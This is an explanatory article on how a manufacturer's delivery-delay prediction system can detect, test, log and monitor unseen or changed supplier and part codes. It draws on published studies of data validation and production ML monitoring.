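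The second check uses 50 codes because two could easily miss a fault. Suppose the system hashes supplier codes into 4,096 slots, and a new code has a 9% chance of sharing a slot with a known supplier. The chance that at least one invented code shares a slot is about 18% with two codes and over 99% with 50. The codes should also vary in length and numeric value, to expose a model that treats the supplier number as a quantity.

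Injected orders must not reach real suppliers, the daily statistics or the training data. If the manufacturer retrained the model on them, 99731 would become a known supplier. It is safer to invent new codes for every run. It is also safer to mark the orders in a separate field than with a special prefix in the code, which might change how the system handles them. The manufacturer should repeat the checks whenever it retrains the model, upgrades a library or changes its purchasing software.

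### Masking and replaying real orders

The manufacturer can also take real orders with known outcomes and replace their supplier codes with invented ones. It might send 500 such order lines, all delivered after the model's training data ended, through the live system and compare the system's average error with that of an attribute-only model on the same lines. The system passes if the two differ by at most 0.2 days, the tolerance suggested for the fallback. *Jenga* (2021) describes a software framework for experiments of this general kind, which measure how errors in data affect predictions.

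The test also fails if the error is well below that of the attribute-only model. When the manufacturer masks the identifier 20417, the prediction should change from 12 days to 6. If it stays near 12, some other field still identifies the supplier. That field is most likely the supplier's delivery history, which a program may be looking up by tax number or company name.

In a replay, which needs no invented data, the manufacturer runs last month's 2,000 lines through both the live programs and the training code and checks that both give the model identical inputs. *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2026) describes a similar check and explains that a mismatch would otherwise cause a failure "with no crash signal". A replay would also catch an encoder that someone refits on each new file. In an example from *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026), such an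 encoder turned "Yes" into 1 in the training data and 0 in the validation data.

A replay is still necessary after careful preparation. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model in live clinical use. Its developers had carefully matched each field in the old records to one in the live system, but the inputs still had different distributions in production.

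### Codes that change or change owners

When a company replaces its purchasing system, every supplier may get a new code overnight. The model can keep using each supplier's history if a table maps the old codes to the new ones. Without that table, all 400 suppliers become unseen entities at once.

A hospital's change of record-keeping system in 2008 gives an idea of how much performance a model could lose. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) trained models on older intensive-care records and tested them on later ones. After the change, a random forest's AUROC fell by 0.29 for predicting deaths and by 0.10 for predicting length of stay. Grouping the raw fields into clinical concepts defined by experts reduced these losses to 0.06 and 0.03. The grouping works much like a mapping table, because it puts different codes for one measurement under a single name. The codes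 stood for measurements, not patients, so these figures can't be used to predict the loss from renumbering suppliers.

Frequent retraining didn't solve the hospital's problem. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) found that models trained on only the previous year's data suddenly lost performance during the changeover. Only models that used the grouped fields and were trained on all earlier years performed as expected throughout.

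Old and new codes can also remain in use together for years. In Welsh general-practice records, *Creating a Research-Ready Data Asset version of primary care data for Wales* found that up to 7.2% of records a year used codes from outside the official system, rising to about 11.1% in 2021. The increase mostly came after the official codes were discontinued in 2018. Practices often used local codes for newer concepts, such as those related to COVID-19. A mapping table therefore needs maintenance long after the official changeover.

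Reuse is harder to detect than renumbering. Suppose supplier 20417 closes and the purchasing department gives its number to a new company. The number is still on the training list, so the system predicts that deliveries will be 12 days late and gives the narrower interval of a supplier with 900 deliveries. To catch this, the list must also include an identifier for the company itself, such as its tax number. Names and addresses are less suitable because companies change them, and every change would raise a false alarm. The simplest way to prevent the problem is to avoid reissuing numbers.

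Programs can also damage a code before it reaches the model. For example, a spreadsheet that reads 00352 as a number will turn it into 352. The manufacturer can remove stray spaces and restore lost zeros, provided it applies the same rule to training data and live orders. It should then count the distinct codes. If the 400 training suppliers now have only 399 codes, the rule has merged two different companies.

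*Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by Breck and colleagues, describes a system that hundreds of product teams at Google used to check several petabytes of data a day. One team had a model that helped collect customer feedback within apps, and the system found values in its live data that never occurred in training. The model didn't recognise these values because the live programs wrote them in lower case, while the training data had capitals inside the words. The team converted the training values to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved.

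### Looking up the code before encoding it

Each time the manufacturer trains a model, the training program should save the model's version and a list of the supplier and part codes used in training, with the number of lines for each code and the suppliers' tax numbers. The program must build this list from the rows that remain after all filtering, not from the supplier register, which includes suppliers that have never delivered.

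When an order arrives, the system cleans the supplier code, translates it with the mapping table and looks it up on the list before encoding it. These steps can hide the fact that a supplier is new.

*XGBOOST Predictor node on data with unseen categorical values*, a forum thread, describes a user of the data-analysis program KNIME who needed such a list. The most useful column in the user's model had around 80 classes, and new ones kept arriving and causing errors. The suggested fix was to store a table of the training classes and remove any row whose class was not in it. This stops the errors, but the manufacturer would still need a fallback or a review for the removed orders.

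Libraries don't always warn users about unfamiliar inputs. In March 2021, the LightGBM user rmminusrslash complained that the library accepted missing values without a warning even if the training data had none. The complaint is issue 4040 on LightGBM's public issue tracker, *missing values during prediction should throw an Exception if missing data wasn't present during training*. LightGBM replaced missing numbers with zero and sent missing categories down the right-hand branch of each split. The user wanted an error by default, or at least a warning, and argued that bugs that change the data are as common as other bugs.

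The maintainers closed the issue and moved the proposal to their general list of feature requests. The proposed warning was about blanks, but LightGBM treats unknown codes as blanks, so the warning could also reveal a new supplier if the supplier column had no blanks in training.

General tools for checking data can also compare codes with a list. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, in *Deequ*, present an Amazon library in which users state what their programs assume about the data, such as which values a column may contain. When TensorFlow's own tool finds an unexpected value, the developer corrects the data or, if the value is valid, adds it to the expected ones (TensorFlow, 2018). Adding a new supplier this way is right for checking data, but it stops the alert while the model still has no training data on that supplier's deliveries. The manufacturer therefore needs to check both the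 register and the training list.

| | On the training list | Not on the training list |
|---|---|---|
| In the supplier register | Ordinary prediction | New supplier: fallback or review |
| Not in the register | Deleted or replaced code: check the mapping table | Probably a damaged code: correct it before predicting |

The system then labels its response with a short *reason code* from a fixed list, such as "new supplier", "new part", "code reused" or "attributes missing". *Unexpected prediction behavior in API Designer Test Queries with missing feature values* describes a user of the Dataiku platform who had no such label. The platform returned a prediction even for an empty query, and the user couldn't tell what data the model had used.

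The reason code has to reach the person who makes the decision, because a fallback looks like any other prediction if a planning spreadsheet imports only the number of days. The system should also log each response with the code as received and after cleaning, the reason code, the model version, and how many earlier lines the model had for the supplier and the part.

### Daily counts and alerts

The manufacturer can count unseen entities every day from this log. It processes 2,000 lines a month, or 100 a day over 20 working days. In the month-by-month count, 7.3% of lines had an unseen part, so about seven lines a day should have one. Unseen suppliers should appear on only two or three lines a month.

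A slow rise in the count suggests that the model needs retraining. A sudden jump more often means that someone has renumbered the suppliers or a program is corrupting the codes. The count should fall on the day a retrained model goes into service. If it doesn't, the system is probably still using the old list.

A count of zero can also be a warning. If lines arrived independently, a day without any unseen parts would occur about once in 2,000 days. Orders for new parts come in clusters, so one such day is weak evidence of a fault, but several in a row suggest that the lookup has stopped working.

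The alert for new suppliers should count distinct supplier codes, not lines, because one new supplier may receive ten lines at once. Suppose the manufacturer sets the alert at three new suppliers in a day. At the estimated rate of 0.12% of lines, chance alone would trigger it about once in 15 years. If the true rate were five times higher, which the Good–Turing estimate can't rule out, there would be five or six false alarms a year. The manufacturer would do better to set the threshold from several months of actual counts.

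False alarms matter because people stop responding to them. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), and some complained of alert fatigue. Better checks can help. In a case study at a large technology company, reported in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), the share of alerts that pointed to real problems was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

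### Errors that take months to appear

The daily count is available immediately, but the error on a new supplier's order can't be measured until the order arrives. This kind of delay matters even in hospitals, where outcomes come much sooner. *Validation is not enough* gives typical delays of 24 to 72 hours for a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate and 3 to 14 days for one that predicts sepsis, and warns that monitoring based on outcomes may detect failures late. If a purchase order is promised in two months, it will provide no evidence about the model's error for at least that long.

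The first outcomes are also misleadingly good, because punctual orders arrive before late ones. Suppose ten order lines from new suppliers are due on 1 June, and the system predicts that each will be 6 days late. Five arrive on time and five arrive 20 days late. On 11 June the monitoring report contains only the five that arrived on time, with an average error of 6 days. Ten days later it contains all ten, and the average error is 10 days.

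The manufacturer can avoid this bias by grouping lines by promised date and waiting, say, 30 days after that date before calculating a group's error. It should list any line still open then as at least 30 days late. It can also count a line as outside the interval once the interval has ended, even if the delivery hasn't arrived. An interval of 6 ± 10.7 days ends 16.7 days after the promised date, so the five missing lines are already outside it on 18 June.

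Some outcomes are never observed, and others change because of the prediction. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found that 15 reported problems with missing or delayed outcomes. One cause is that corrective action can prevent the outcome. If a buyer cancels an order because the system predicts a long delay, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. The log should therefore record cancellations and whether the buyer followed up with the supplier.

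Once the outcomes are in, the manufacturer should report the error by how many earlier lines from the supplier the model had when it made the prediction. The log must record that number with the prediction, since the supplier may make several other deliveries before the order arrives. Based on the partial-pooling example, the typical error should fall from 5.83 days with no earlier lines to 5.42 with three and 5.08 with thirty. If the error is 8 days for new suppliers, the fallback doesn't suit them, and if it stays flat as deliveries build up, the system isn't using the new delivery data.

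This report takes a long time to become precise for suppliers because only about 29 lines a year (0.12%) come from new ones. Even if those lines were independent, the typical error measured from them would have a standard error of about 0.8 days. The measurement could reveal a typical error of 8 days but not one of 6.5. Unseen parts provide about 1,750 lines a year, so the manufacturer can learn much sooner whether the fallback for parts works.

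### How often deployed systems go wrong

Published evidence on this is thin. In the 2025 survey, 70% of respondents had encountered problems in running systems. Poor model output was the most common type, at 38%, and the causes included changes in the data, poor data quality and unseen edge cases. The survey didn't count new entities separately, and its respondents were volunteers, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It does suggest that many failures would persist, because 23% of respondents didn't monitor their systems and about 40% needed at least three days to find and fix a problem, long enough for the manufacturer to process 300 lines.

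There is also little evidence that monitoring tools work. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims came from the websites of companies that offer such tools.

None of these studies or reports describes an incident with a new supplier. The clearest cases, Google's capital letters and the hospital's new record system, involved familiar things under unfamiliar codes. Such a change affects many records at once, so someone is likely to notice it. A new supplier with two or three lines a month could get poor predictions for years without anyone investigating, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that such incidents are rare.
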